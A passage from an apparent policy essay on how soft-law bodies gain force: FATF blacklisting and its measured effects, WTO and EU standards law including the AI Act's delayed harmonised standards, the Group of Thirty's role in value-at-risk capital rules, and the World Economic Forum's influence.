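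This calculation hurts small countries most. If a large bank earns $50,000 a year from handling payments for a bank on a Pacific island, and the island's listing adds $60,000 a year to the cost of checks, the large bank will close the account even if it believes every customer is honest. Firms on the island then pay more to trade, and families pay more to receive money from relatives abroad. Morse found that bankers, who seldom ask for more regulation, often lead the demand for reform in listed countries. In the Philippines, the remittance industry led it.

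### What the studies found

FATF's first list, from 2000 to 2006, named 23 "non-cooperative countries and territories". In December 2001, Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people and 400 offshore banks, became the first to face countermeasures (described in Money Laundering Bulletin's *Nauru in deep FATF water*). J. C. Sharman studied the blacklists of this period in seven tax havens, Austria and Switzerland, using interviews, press reports, official documents and financial data. He concluded that blacklisting damaged states' reputations among investors, and that states adopted costly reforms because capital had fled or they expected it to. The interviews are good evidence of what officials feared, but all nine cases were under pressure, so the study cannot show what would have happened without the lists.

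Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and her later book compare how listed and unlisted countries adopted strong laws against terrorist financing under the current system, which began in 2010. About 20 countries had such laws in 2009, and more than 100 had them six years later. Within 60 months, almost every listed country had one, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. Morse estimates that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. Germany and Brazil, which FATF never listed, moved more slowly than many listed countries.

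Some of this gap comes from the procedure itself, because FATF picks countries with weak laws, gives them a detailed plan and keeps them on the list until they carry it out. Diplomatic pressure and technical help could produce the same result even if banks did not react. Morse replies that countries where cross-border banking matters most complied fastest, as we would expect if market pressure were at work. The effect on crime is much harder to establish. She reports fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after countries adopt strong laws, but cautions that the laws may not be the cause, and there is no good data on money laundering.

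The largest estimate of financial harm comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021). They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. Listed countries often have other troubles that scare off investors, so they assembled 2,842 variables that might matter, from exchange rates to American interest rates. A machine-learning method called lasso selected the variables that best predicted capital inflows and those that best predicted listing, and the final regression controlled for both sets. Inflows were lower by 7.6 per cent of GDP around the time of listing (95 per cent confidence interval about 4.6 to 10.5 per cent). For a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, this means $1.9 billion less foreign money each quarter.

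That figure is probably too high. It covers a window from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after, and the effect shrinks to 4.8 per cent when the window is one quarter on each side. Listing episodes made up only 0.7 per cent of the observations. Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, used related methods and also looked for a sudden drop on the date of publication. They found a much smaller fall, and inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after a country left the list. The table compares these results with those of Morse, Kudrle, Balakina and colleagues, and Collin and colleagues, as Kida and Paetzold report them.

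| Study | Data | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on bank flows |
| Balakina and colleagues (2016) | 126 countries, 2000–2015 | No consistent effect on net bank flows; outflows rise |
| Collin and colleagues (2016) | Payments between banks, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received; no consistent effect on payments sent |
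| Morse (2019) | 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows fall by 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold (2021) | 81 countries, 28 of them listed, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) | Bank, capital and currency flows | Inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Morse's estimate for bank flows is fragile. Missing data for the control variables left her with only ten listed countries. With all 47 listed countries included, and without those controls, the estimated fall shrinks to between 2 and 3 per cent and is no longer statistically significant. Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that such estimates depend on the choice of sample, citing work by Case-Ruchala and Nance. A study from La Trobe University in Australia, *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), found that greylisting was associated with harmful outcomes mainly between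 2008 and 2015, and with some favourable ones later.

The evidence that listing changes laws is therefore stronger than the evidence that it drives away money. Listing could change laws without driving away much money if governments act on the harm they expect. The La Trobe study reports that businesses and civil society groups used the threat of economic damage to press governments to comply, and that governments used it to weaken opposition to new laws, although the evidence of damage was mostly anecdotal at the time. Monaco's early legislation fits this account. A finance minister who has to decide within a year has little reason to wait for economists to agree on the size of the effect.

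### Endorsement by the Security Council

The UN Security Council, which can bind every state, also supported the Recommendations. Its Resolution 1373 of September 2001 obliged all states to criminalise terrorist financing and freeze terrorists' assets. Resolution 1617 of July 2005 "strongly urged" them to implement FATF's Recommendations, and Resolution 2462 of 2019 repeated this call for the revised Recommendations. The Council's urging created no legal duty, so the Recommendations remained soft law. But governments could cite the endorsement in response to complaints that a club of rich countries had imposed its rules on everyone else.

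FATF, in turn, helps enforce the Council's binding decisions. Recommendation 6 requires countries to apply UN sanctions against terrorists, and evaluators publish a grade for each country's compliance. The Council's own counter-terrorism staff also visit countries, but most of their reports are confidential. In June 2026 FATF amended Recommendation 6 to match two later resolutions, which exempt humanitarian aid from asset freezes.

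### The harm to non-profit organisations

The most serious criticism of FATF concerns Recommendation 8, on non-profit organisations. The recommendation dates from October 2001, when governments feared that charities were financing al-Qaeda, and it described non-profits as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. A government that wanted to control its critics could present new restrictions on non-profits as an international obligation.

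Several governments have used laws against illicit finance to restrict civil society groups. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law against the financing of weapons of mass destruction, a subject on which FATF had criticised it. The same law let the interior ministry inspect associations and suspend staff facing terrorism charges. That month, weeks before an election, Uganda froze the accounts of two prominent civil society groups on suspicion of terrorist financing. Amnesty International argued in 2023 that India had used laws it tightened under FATF's influence to prosecute activists and freeze their organisations' money. Amnesty's Indian office had closed in 2020 after the authorities froze its accounts.

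Russia and Ethiopia restricted foreign funding of civil society for their own reasons, but FATF gave them a respectable justification and sometimes a deadline. Foreign governments found it awkward to object to measures that they had themselves demanded in general terms.

FATF has responded by rewriting the standard. In 2016 it dropped the claim that non-profits are particularly vulnerable and told countries to identify the few at real risk. In 2021 its review of its own side effects included the undue targeting of non-profits. In November 2023 it revised Recommendation 8 again, requiring measures to be focused, proportionate and based on risk, so that excessive control counts as a breach. Its 2024 evaluation rated India only partially compliant with the Recommendation. The new round of evaluations, which applies the 2023 text, produced its first two reports in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). Since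 then FATF has continued to remind governments, most recently in October 2026, that action on grey-listed countries must not disrupt legitimate non-profit work.

These changes remove the excuse, but they put little pressure on a government that ignores them. In the previous round, failing grades on any three of six key Recommendations could make a country a candidate for listing, and Recommendation 8 was not one of the six. A government could therefore harass charities and still stay off the list if its banking rules were sound. Banks can also turn charities away to avoid risk, whatever the standard says.

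Critics also object to the choice of countries. *Do Things Fall Apart?* (2024) argues that listing is biased and falls disproportionately on developing countries. FATF has grey-listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, but politics does shape its decisions. Ukraine has repeatedly asked for Russia to be blacklisted, but the members have gone no further than suspending Russia's membership in 2023. In 2024 FATF agreed to concentrate on its own members, rich countries, and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion, and to list the poorest countries only if they pose a significant risk. It listed Kuwait in February 2026, which fits the new policy, but it listed Papua New Guinea on the same day.

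### What the mechanism needs

A list like this needs a standard that outsiders can check. An evaluator can read a country's statutes to see whether terrorist financing is a crime. The effectiveness of its police and courts is a matter of judgement, and Morse observes that even experts disagree about it. The available numbers can mislead. Ferwerda, Deleanu and Unger (2019) point out that FATF uses suspicion reports from banks as an indicator, although countries have no common definition of such a report, and that this vagueness helps countries avoid blacklisting. Monaco's 10 per cent rise in reports could reflect more vigilance or only more paperwork.

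Reviewers must also be able to inspect a country from the inside. FATF's reviewers can question officials and banks because countries in the network agree in advance to evaluation, and because staying outside the network can itself lead to a review. The visit before a country is removed from the list matters as much as the first one, because without it a country could get off the list by passing laws that nobody applies.

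Finally, third parties have to react to the listing, and the listed country has to need them. North Korea and Iran had already lost most of their foreign banking to sanctions, so blacklisting could do them little further harm. Iran has carried out only a minority of its 2016 action plan. The United States is too important for banks to avoid. It has never been on the grey list, although FATF's evaluators gave it a failing grade in 2016 for not knowing who owned American companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies from it.

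## How law gives force to technical standards

FATF depends on banks to give its standards force. Technical standards often have stronger backing, because a treaty or statute attaches legal consequences to them. A technical standard is a voluntary document, approved by a recognised body, that sets rules or characteristics for a product or for how a company makes it. If a government makes the same content compulsory, trade lawyers call the result a technical regulation. World Trade Organization (WTO) law pushes governments to base such regulations on international standards, and EU law gives an advantage to companies that follow European standards, a method the EU now uses for AI.

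### How committees write a standard

The main international standards for AI come from JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each national body on the committee has one vote. A national body proposes a subject, and work normally starts if two thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and at least five promise experts. A working group drafts the text and revises it in response to comments. National bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on the draft, which passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. ISO calls this consensus, meaning that no important interest maintains its opposition on a point of substance.

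The usual target for developing a standard is about three years, which is slow for AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) adds that ISO and IEC respond to their members' proposals rather than setting their own agenda, and that they typically revise a standard only every five years. They also sell most of their standards, because royalties provide part of their funding.

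In Europe, the equivalent bodies are CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC. They work in much the same way, but large countries' votes count for more. Unlike ISO, they also require every member to adopt each new European standard as its national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

### The duty to use international standards in trade law

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, has bound WTO members since 1995. Under Article 2.4, a government that regulates a product must use relevant international standards "as a basis for" its rules if such standards exist or are nearly complete. It may depart from them only where they would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate objective, for instance because of the country's climate. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation pursues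 a listed objective, such as health or national security, and accords with international standards, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless the complaining country proves otherwise.

Here a treaty clause gives technical standards legal force. The commitment is unusually open-ended because governments agreed to give weight to standards that nobody had yet written.

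A dispute over tinned fish showed the EU how law can give force to a technical standard. Since 1989 a European regulation had reserved the name "sardines" on tins for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly off Europe and North Africa. Peru exported a Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body run by two UN agencies, allowed such fish to be called sardines with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines". Peru complained that the EU had ignored the standard. According to the legal database InforMEA, the central question was whether a state can use a norm from outside the WTO to challenge a trade restriction.

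The EU argued that only standards adopted by consensus count, and that Codex had not shown consensus on the standard in dispute. In 2002 the WTO Appellate Body, then the highest court for trade disputes, rejected the argument. ISO and IEC's definition of a standard requires consensus, but the negotiators of the trade agreement left that requirement out of theirs and added a note that the agreement also covers documents not based on consensus. The judges concluded that the omission was deliberate. They did not have to rule on a standard that a minority had opposed, because nothing in the record showed that Codex lacked consensus.

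The judges also rejected the EU's view that a "rational relationship" between a regulation and a standard is enough. They held that the two must be very closely related, and that a regulation contradicting a standard cannot be based on it. The EU's regulation was older than the trade agreement, but the duty to base regulations on international standards also covers laws already in force. A new international standard can therefore put an old law in breach. Peru had to prove that the Codex standard would serve the EU's aims, and the judges held that it had done so. In 2003 the EU changed its rules to let other species be sold as sardines.

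### Why a closed club's standard would not count

Ten years later, a dispute about tuna set a limit on which bodies can write such standards. In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, so some crews chase the dolphins and encircle both with a net. The United States did not allow tuna caught this way to carry a "dolphin-safe" label. Mexico's fleet used the method under the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP). Crowley and Howse, in *Tuna–Dolphin II*, describe the AIDCP as a regional regime among governments. Its definition of "dolphin-safe" accepts the method if no dolphin dies or suffers serious injury. Mexico argued that this definition was an international standard that the United States should have used.

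The WTO Appellate Body disagreed in 2012, ruling that the AIDCP's definition gave Mexico no rights under Article 2.4. An international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, without discrimination and "at every stage of standards development". New countries could join the AIDCP only by invitation, and the existing parties decided on invitations by consensus. Mexico called the invitation a formality. The judges replied that it would be one if every country that asked were automatically invited, but Mexico had not shown this. Mexico won that phase of the dispute on the separate ground that the American rules discriminated against its tuna, and the United States later revised them.

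The judges were generous on other points. *Tuna* (2012), a comment on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, notes that a body need not be a formal organisation or have standard-setting as its main work, and that a single standard may be enough. But its standardising work has to be "recognised". As evidence of recognition, the judges would look at how many countries took part and whether the body had followed principles that WTO members agreed in 2000, which include transparency, impartiality and consensus. So consensus still helps a body to qualify, even though the sardines ruling had dropped it as a condition.

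Suppose the nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration wrote a safety test for AI-controlled surgical robots, and Japan, one of the nine, banned robots that failed it. If a country outside the group complained, Japan could not rely on the presumption in Article 2.5 and would have to defend the test on its merits. Japan also could not complain that an outsider had failed to use the test, since Article 2.4 would not cover the test. The group could avoid both problems by letting any WTO member join on request, but it would have to do so before drafting began. It could also hand the subject to ISO and IEC, though the procedure would be slower and involve more participants.

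The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers only goods and the ways of making them, so it applies to AI inside a medical device, such as a surgical robot, or a toy. A model that customers use over the internet is more naturally classed as a service, and the WTO's agreement on services contains no general duty to use international standards. Lawyers disagree about which agreement covers a model that customers download. Governments could also justify their own rules for the most capable models on grounds of national security. Enforcement has weakened too. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. A government that loses before a first-instance panel can therefore stall the ruling by appealing. Trade law is at present a reason to write frontier AI standards in open bodies, but only a weak means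 of making anyone follow them.

### From a Commission request to a presumption of conformity

EU law works on companies directly. Since 1985 the EU has written many of its product laws in general terms, for instance that toys must not endanger children's health, and left the detail to standards bodies. A standard passes through six steps before it has legal effect:

1. The European Commission sends a request to one or more of the European standards bodies.
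2. A technical committee drafts the text.
3. National standards bodies invite public comments on the draft and vote on it, a stage called the enquiry.
4. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final version.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law.
6. The Commission publishes the standard's number and title in the EU's Official Journal.

After the last step, the authorities must presume that a product following this harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose another method, but must then show that the product meets each requirement. An authority can still prove that a product is dangerous even if it follows the standard. Few small manufacturers have the staff to prove compliance another way, so most treat the standard as if it were law.

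In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the legal status of standards produced by this procedure. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock from a supplier, Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The repairs cost about €1.55 million, and the builder sued for breach of contract. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such rock, which CEN, a private association, had written. The Court held that it could, because the Commission had requested the standard, monitored the work and published the reference, which made the standard part of EU law. The Court also held that the standard did not bind Irish judges when they decided whether the rock was fit to sell under the contract, so a company can meet a harmonised standard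 and still lose a lawsuit.

People should be able to read a standard that is part of the law, but the Official Journal gives only the reference and the standards bodies sell the text. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' copyright, and a lower court agreed. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision. It held that people need access to such standards to know their rights and duties, and that this public interest outweighed the commercial one. The Court did not abolish the copyright, so the bodies can still sell their texts, but anyone may request them from the Commission. Such requests threaten the royalties that help pay for standards work, and ISO and IEC sued the Commission in late 2024 over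 the release of standards.

An ISO standard that a law cites but does not publish may not bind everyone. EU law requires the tar and nicotine in cigarettes to be measured by ISO methods that the Official Journal never published. The EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that these methods could bind manufacturers, who had access to them, but not the general public.

### The AI Act's late standards

Article 40 of the EU's AI Act extends this system to AI. According to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies, a high-risk AI system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet whichever requirements of Articles 9 to 15 the standard covers. Those articles cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The act treats an AI system as high-risk either because of its use, such as screening job applicants,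 or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift. Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems if they apply the standards in full. Otherwise, they have to pay an outside certifier.

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the act became law, and wanted them by 30 April 2025. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC whose experts come largely from industry, took on the work and missed the deadline. The standards expert Adam Leon Smith gives three reasons: the scope and complexity of the task, the need for agreement in one of the largest and most varied European committees in memory, and legal requirements that no existing international work covered. Outsiders could hardly follow the delay. Before the first drafts went out for comment, they needed access to the meetings or a patient reading of the minutes to get a clear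 picture, according to a writer on the AI Standards Hub. The complaint has reached the EU's own watchdog, the European Ombudsman, which published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* in 2026.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on delayed AI standards whenever the enquiry went well, and to have the committee deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. It is a considerable concession, because a flawed first version would carry the legal presumption while the committee prepared a second. The first standard seems to have gone through the full procedure anyway, since CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal vote that closed on 11 June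 2026.

That standard, EN 18286, tells providers of AI systems how to run a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to control its own work. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, so the Commission's review and publication took three months. According to a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has 18 published documents and 35 in development. The standard on risk management is still unfinished.

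Most high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. Obligations for high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Commission had proposed starting the obligations once standards or other guidance were ready, with these dates as the latest possible, so the pace of the standards committees would have helped decide when the law took effect. Parliament and the member states fixed the dates instead.

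The committees still had a good deal of influence on the timetable. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as a reason for the change, along with the late creation of national authorities and certification arrangements. The omnibus was also part of a wider campaign to cut red tape for European companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the omnibus only bought time. The 2024 act did not make its obligations depend on standards, so the EU could have let them apply and left companies to prove compliance in other ways, but it judged that too burdensome.

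Under Article 41 of the 2024 act, the Commission may write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, including a text that neglects fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable harmonised standard exists or is expected soon. Systems that follow the specifications enjoy the same presumption of conformity as those that follow harmonised standards, but companies have less freedom to ignore the specifications because they must justify any alternative as at least equivalent. If a harmonised standard on the same subject appears later, the Commission has to withdraw its own text. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists common specifications among the aids that companies should have before the new dates, so the Commission may still use the power.

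### How much of this reaches frontier models

The standards that support the EU's AI Act have very little direct effect on frontier models. The act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains, and JTC 21, the European committee writing the standards, works on the systems. A presentation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) describes the committee's standards as help with the requirements for high-risk systems. If a company builds recruitment software on a frontier model, the standards apply to the software. The act obliges the model's developer to give the company some of the information it will need about the model, but no JTC 21 standard specifies which dangerous abilities the developer should test for.

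Article 40 of the 2024 act also gives a presumption of conformity to general-purpose models that follow harmonised standards, but JTC 21's present request does not cover the obligations for those models. For now, a code of practice endorsed by the Commission serves in place of such standards.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies more directly to developers, because any organisation that makes or uses AI can adopt it. It requires a management system for AI, with a policy, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Outside auditors certify companies against it, and Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The standard has no legal effect of its own, though a customer can require the certificate in a contract. The certificate does not mean that a model is safe, because a developer could satisfy the auditors with good procedures for assessing risk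 and still release a model that its competitors would have held back.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also gives no presumption under the AI Act. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 as a separate text, and companies now need guides such as Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* to explain which evidence serves which purpose. The WTO treats CEN and CENELEC as regional bodies because only some countries can join, so EN 18286 is not an international standard and gives the EU no presumption under WTO rules. An exporter's government might argue that, for AI inside products, the EU should have built on ISO/IEC 42001. That argument would be hard to win, since EN 18286 is voluntary and the EU could answer that a general management standard does not do enough to protect the people an AI system affects.

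### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not say what level is acceptable or who decides. The unfinished standard on risk management is supposed to make the requirement usable. Article 9 is therefore a good test of the claim, often made by defenders of this system, that standards are technical detail and the political choices are left to the legislature.

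A hospital might use a system to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. For every 10,000 patients, one setting might miss 5 heart attacks and wrongly move 900 people to the front of the queue, while another might miss 12 and wrongly move 300. Measuring these errors is technical work, and a standard can specify how to do it. Whether 600 fewer false alarms justify seven more missed heart attacks depends on how much the harm to each group matters. Statisticians have no special authority on that question, and the patients who would wait longer may well disagree with the hospital.

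A standards committee can make the value judgement itself by fixing a maximum rate of missed cases, or it can leave the judgement to the provider, the company that sells the product, by requiring it to set and document its own criteria. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, takes the second approach. So does ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an organisation to adopt criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks but lets it decide what they are. If a harmonised standard did the same, the authorities would have to presume that a provider that had followed the procedure had met the law, even if they would have chosen different criteria.

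This clause is therefore not merely technical, though many others are, such as those setting the format of a system's logs. Public authorities keep some control. The Commission can decline to publish a standard's reference, and since the James Elliott case the Court of Justice can interpret its text. But these checks work best when a standard contradicts the law, and any reasonable threshold is compatible with a law that requires only that risk be "acceptable".

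For frontier models, the equivalent clause would state how likely a model may be to help someone make a biological weapon before its developer has to withhold it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* treats such thresholds as matters of "risk appetite and values" and therefore recommends that a group of like-minded governments set them, since it could agree faster than ISO's broad membership. The paper rates the group's legitimacy as low. If the group were closed, its members could still write the threshold into their own laws, but under the tuna ruling, trade law would not require other countries to use it.

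## What invitation-only economic forums can and cannot do

Invitation-only forums such as the World Economic Forum can influence what governments and companies decide, but they have no authority over them and no means of punishing them. Because guests make no decisions there on anyone's behalf, these forums cannot write a risk threshold into law, whereas a closed group of governments can at least do so in its members' own laws.

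Organisers and guests exert this influence in four ways. They can name a problem, so that officials start to treat it as one. They can supply a ready-made solution, which an agency under pressure may find easier to adopt than inventing its own. They can assemble a coalition whose members then act on their own authority. They can also draw people into a circle, some of whom later take public office. Ready-made solutions are the easiest to study because a researcher can compare the forum's text with the eventual rule. Bank regulation is a well-documented example.

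### From a private report to a capital rule

Since 1978 the Group of Thirty has brought together, by invitation, about thirty central bankers, commercial bankers and economists. In the early 1990s regulators were worried about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a currency or a bond. Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of J.P. Morgan, led the Group's study of them, published in July 1993. American Banker's *Rise in derivatives poses no fundamental risks to market study says* reported that only four of the 24 recommendations were for regulators, and that those four avoided contentious matters such as minimum capital. FX Markets' *Group Of Thirty Derivatives Report Urges Self-Regulation By Market* summarized the study's message as a need for stricter internal controls at firms but no new regulation.

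One recommendation was that dealers measure their market risk daily as value-at-risk, the loss that a statistical model predicts a portfolio will exceed only rarely over a set period. If a bank's ten-day value-at-risk at 99 per cent confidence is $10 million, the model predicts a larger loss in one ten-day period out of a hundred.

The 1988 Accord had dealt almost entirely with borrowers who fail to repay, so the Basel Committee was working on a separate capital charge for trading losses. In April 1993, three months before the Group's report, it proposed a standard formula for all banks. In April 1995 it proposed letting banks use their own value-at-risk models instead, and it adopted that option in January 1996. The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) gives the rule, which uses a ten-day horizon and 99 per cent confidence:

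required capital = the higher of (a) the previous day's value-at-risk and (b) 3 × the average value-at-risk of the last 60 business days

A bank whose estimates averaged $10 million therefore needed at least $30 million of capital. The previous day's estimate mattered only if it exceeded three times the average. If the bank's losses had exceeded its model's predictions too often, supervisors could raise the multiplier to as much as 4, which would require $40 million.

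Banks argued that their models were precise and that a multiplier of three was too high. The Committee kept it because extreme price movements are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply, and because the past can be a poor guide to the future. But it relaxed the 1995 draft's requirement that banks add up their estimates for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities as if the worst could happen in all of them at once. The final text let banks account for the chance that gains in one market would offset losses in another. Under the draft, a bank with a value-at-risk of $6 million on interest rates and $8 million on currencies would have needed $42 million of capital, three times the $14 million total. If the two risks are unrelated, the combined estimate is about √(6² + 8²) = $10 million, so the final rule required $30 million.

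American regulators made the amendment binding in September 1996. Any bank with significant exposure to market risk had to use its own model from January 1998 (Federal Register, 1996). The rules for supervising banks now included a measure that J.P. Morgan and other large banks had developed to manage their own trading.

### What 2008 did to the models

A model that works at 99 per cent confidence should underestimate a bank's daily loss on two or three trading days a year. The Swiss bank UBS reported 29 such days in 2007. In 2009 the Basel Committee acknowledged that most banks' trading losses in the crisis had been much larger than the capital its market-risk rules required.

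Many models were fitted to data from the calm markets of the mid-2000s, so they gave low estimates just before prices moved violently. Value-at-risk also ignores the size of the rare losses. Two portfolios can both have a value-at-risk of $10 million even though one would lose $12 million in a very bad fortnight and the other $200 million. Under the 1996 rule, both needed the same capital. The Committee had known about these weaknesses and insisted on the multiplier because of them, but tripling the estimates did not correct their flaws.

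The Committee first amended the rule by requiring banks, from the end of 2011, to add a second value-at-risk, calculated as if markets were going through a year of severe stress. A bank with an ordinary average of $10 million and a stressed average of $25 million now needed 3 × $10 million + 3 × $25 million = $105 million of capital. In standards of 2016 and 2019, the Committee replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of cases, which does distinguish between the two portfolios. The EU, Britain and the United States have yet to apply these rules, so large banks there that use their own models still calculate this part of their capital with value-at-risk.

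### How much the Group of Thirty caused

The report was influential. Five years later, according to American Banker's *Landmark Derivatives Guide By Group of 30 Credited for Keeping Industry*, an official at the American agency that supervises national banks called it "a very solid template". Tsingou's *Club governance and the making of global financial rules* (2014) attributes such influence to the Group's working as a club. Its members hold, or have held, senior posts in both public institutions and private finance, and they share an idea of what good regulation looks like. They get a hearing because of their prestige and keep it by producing useful policy work. On this account, the club sets agendas, builds consensus before officials negotiate, and gives private firms a way to influence rules without appearing to lobby.

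The timing fits Tsingou's argument, since the Committee offered banks only a standard formula before the report and accepted their models after it. But other explanations fit too. The Committee wrote that it allowed models in response to "the industry's request", and did not credit the Group. GlobalCapital's *Value-at-Risk Methodologies* reports that two industry bodies, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association and the Derivatives Policy Group, also recommended value-at-risk. The Committee also set its own numbers, choosing a ten-day horizon and a 99 per cent confidence level, whereas the Group's report had suggested one day and about two standard deviations.

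The report probably made value-at-risk respectable sooner, by presenting as good practice a method that a few large banks used. The 1996 rule would probably have been adopted without it, because the banks wanted to use their models and had other ways to say so. Tsingou's study draws on more than 80 interviews, which are good evidence of how insiders see the club but weaker evidence of its influence, because members of a prestigious club have some reason to think that it matters.

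The report's larger effect may have been to help prevent new rules. Congress considered legislation on derivatives in 1993 and 1994 but passed none. *Landmark development*, a trade-press retrospective, reports that some people credit the Group with staving off harsh regulation. This claim is harder to check than the one about value-at-risk because there is no law to compare with the Group's text.

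The policy community that had shaped the old financial rules survived the crisis, and Tsingou argues in *The Club Rules in Global Financial Governance* that it also produced many of the ideas for reforming them. In January 2009 the Group of Thirty published a plan that covered risk management, capital and liquidity, and recommended restricting large banks' risky trading for their own profit. Volcker, who led that work, became an adviser to President Obama a few weeks later. Obama adopted the trading restriction in January 2010, two days after his party lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and Congress enacted it that July as the "Volcker Rule". The proposal and Volcker had both moved from a private forum into government, and the banks lobbied against the rule. The rule owes something to the Group, but Volcker would have had access to the president without the Group because he had beaten inflation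 as head of the Federal Reserve.

### Who pays for the World Economic Forum, and what has come of it

The World Economic Forum is a not-for-profit foundation in Geneva that Klaus Schwab, a German professor of business, set up in 1971. Its co-chairs are Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drug company Roche. The Forum is best known for its annual meeting in Davos, in the Swiss Alps. About 3,000 people from more than 130 countries attended in January 2026, including over 400 political leaders and 830 chief executives and chairs.

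Companies provide most of the Forum's money. *Inside Davos' pricey power club* (Lake, 2026) puts annual membership at between $75,000 and $758,000, plus up to $35,000 for each delegate's badge. A company in the top tier that sends five people could pay $933,000 before hotel costs. Companies that pay more get better access to senior officials, including places on panels and at closed roundtables. Political leaders attend for free, so their presence is part of what the Forum sells.

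Some projects launched in Davos have continued after the meeting. Gavi, which buys vaccines for children in poor countries, started there in January 2000 and now has its own board and a budget of billions of dollars. The Davos launch brought Gavi publicity and probably some donors, but Bill Gates's foundation had already pledged $750 million in 1999, and the World Health Organization and UNICEF had already agreed to take part.

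The Forum did more for climate reporting, though the text it helped produce became law only after a standards body had rewritten it. At the 2007 meeting, companies and environmental groups formed the Climate Disclosure Standards Board to write a common format for reporting climate risks. In 2020 the Forum and the four largest accounting firms published common measures for companies' social and environmental performance. The IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards most countries use, absorbed the 2007 board in 2022 and invited the Forum to help prepare its new sustainability standards. The Foundation issued the first two in June 2023, and Australia has required large companies to report under a version of the climate standard since 2025.

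Other coalitions rely on promises to buy. In the First Movers Coalition, launched in 2021, more than 100 companies have committed to buy low-carbon steel, fuel and other goods. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) values these commitments at $19 billion and reports 15 government partners. A steelmaker can use a firm purchase commitment to seek a bank loan, which it cannot do with a communiqué. The $19 billion is still only promised, however, and buyers will pay only once the goods are available at an acceptable price.

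The Forum also selects people early in their careers. Its 1993 class of "Global Leaders for Tomorrow" included Angela Merkel, already a federal minister, and Tony Blair, then his party's spokesman on home affairs. The choice of Merkel and Blair suggests that the Forum's selectors can recognise talent, but it is weak evidence that the programme helps anyone win office. The Forum now runs a similar programme, Young Global Leaders, through a foundation it controls.

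### Frontier AI at the Forum

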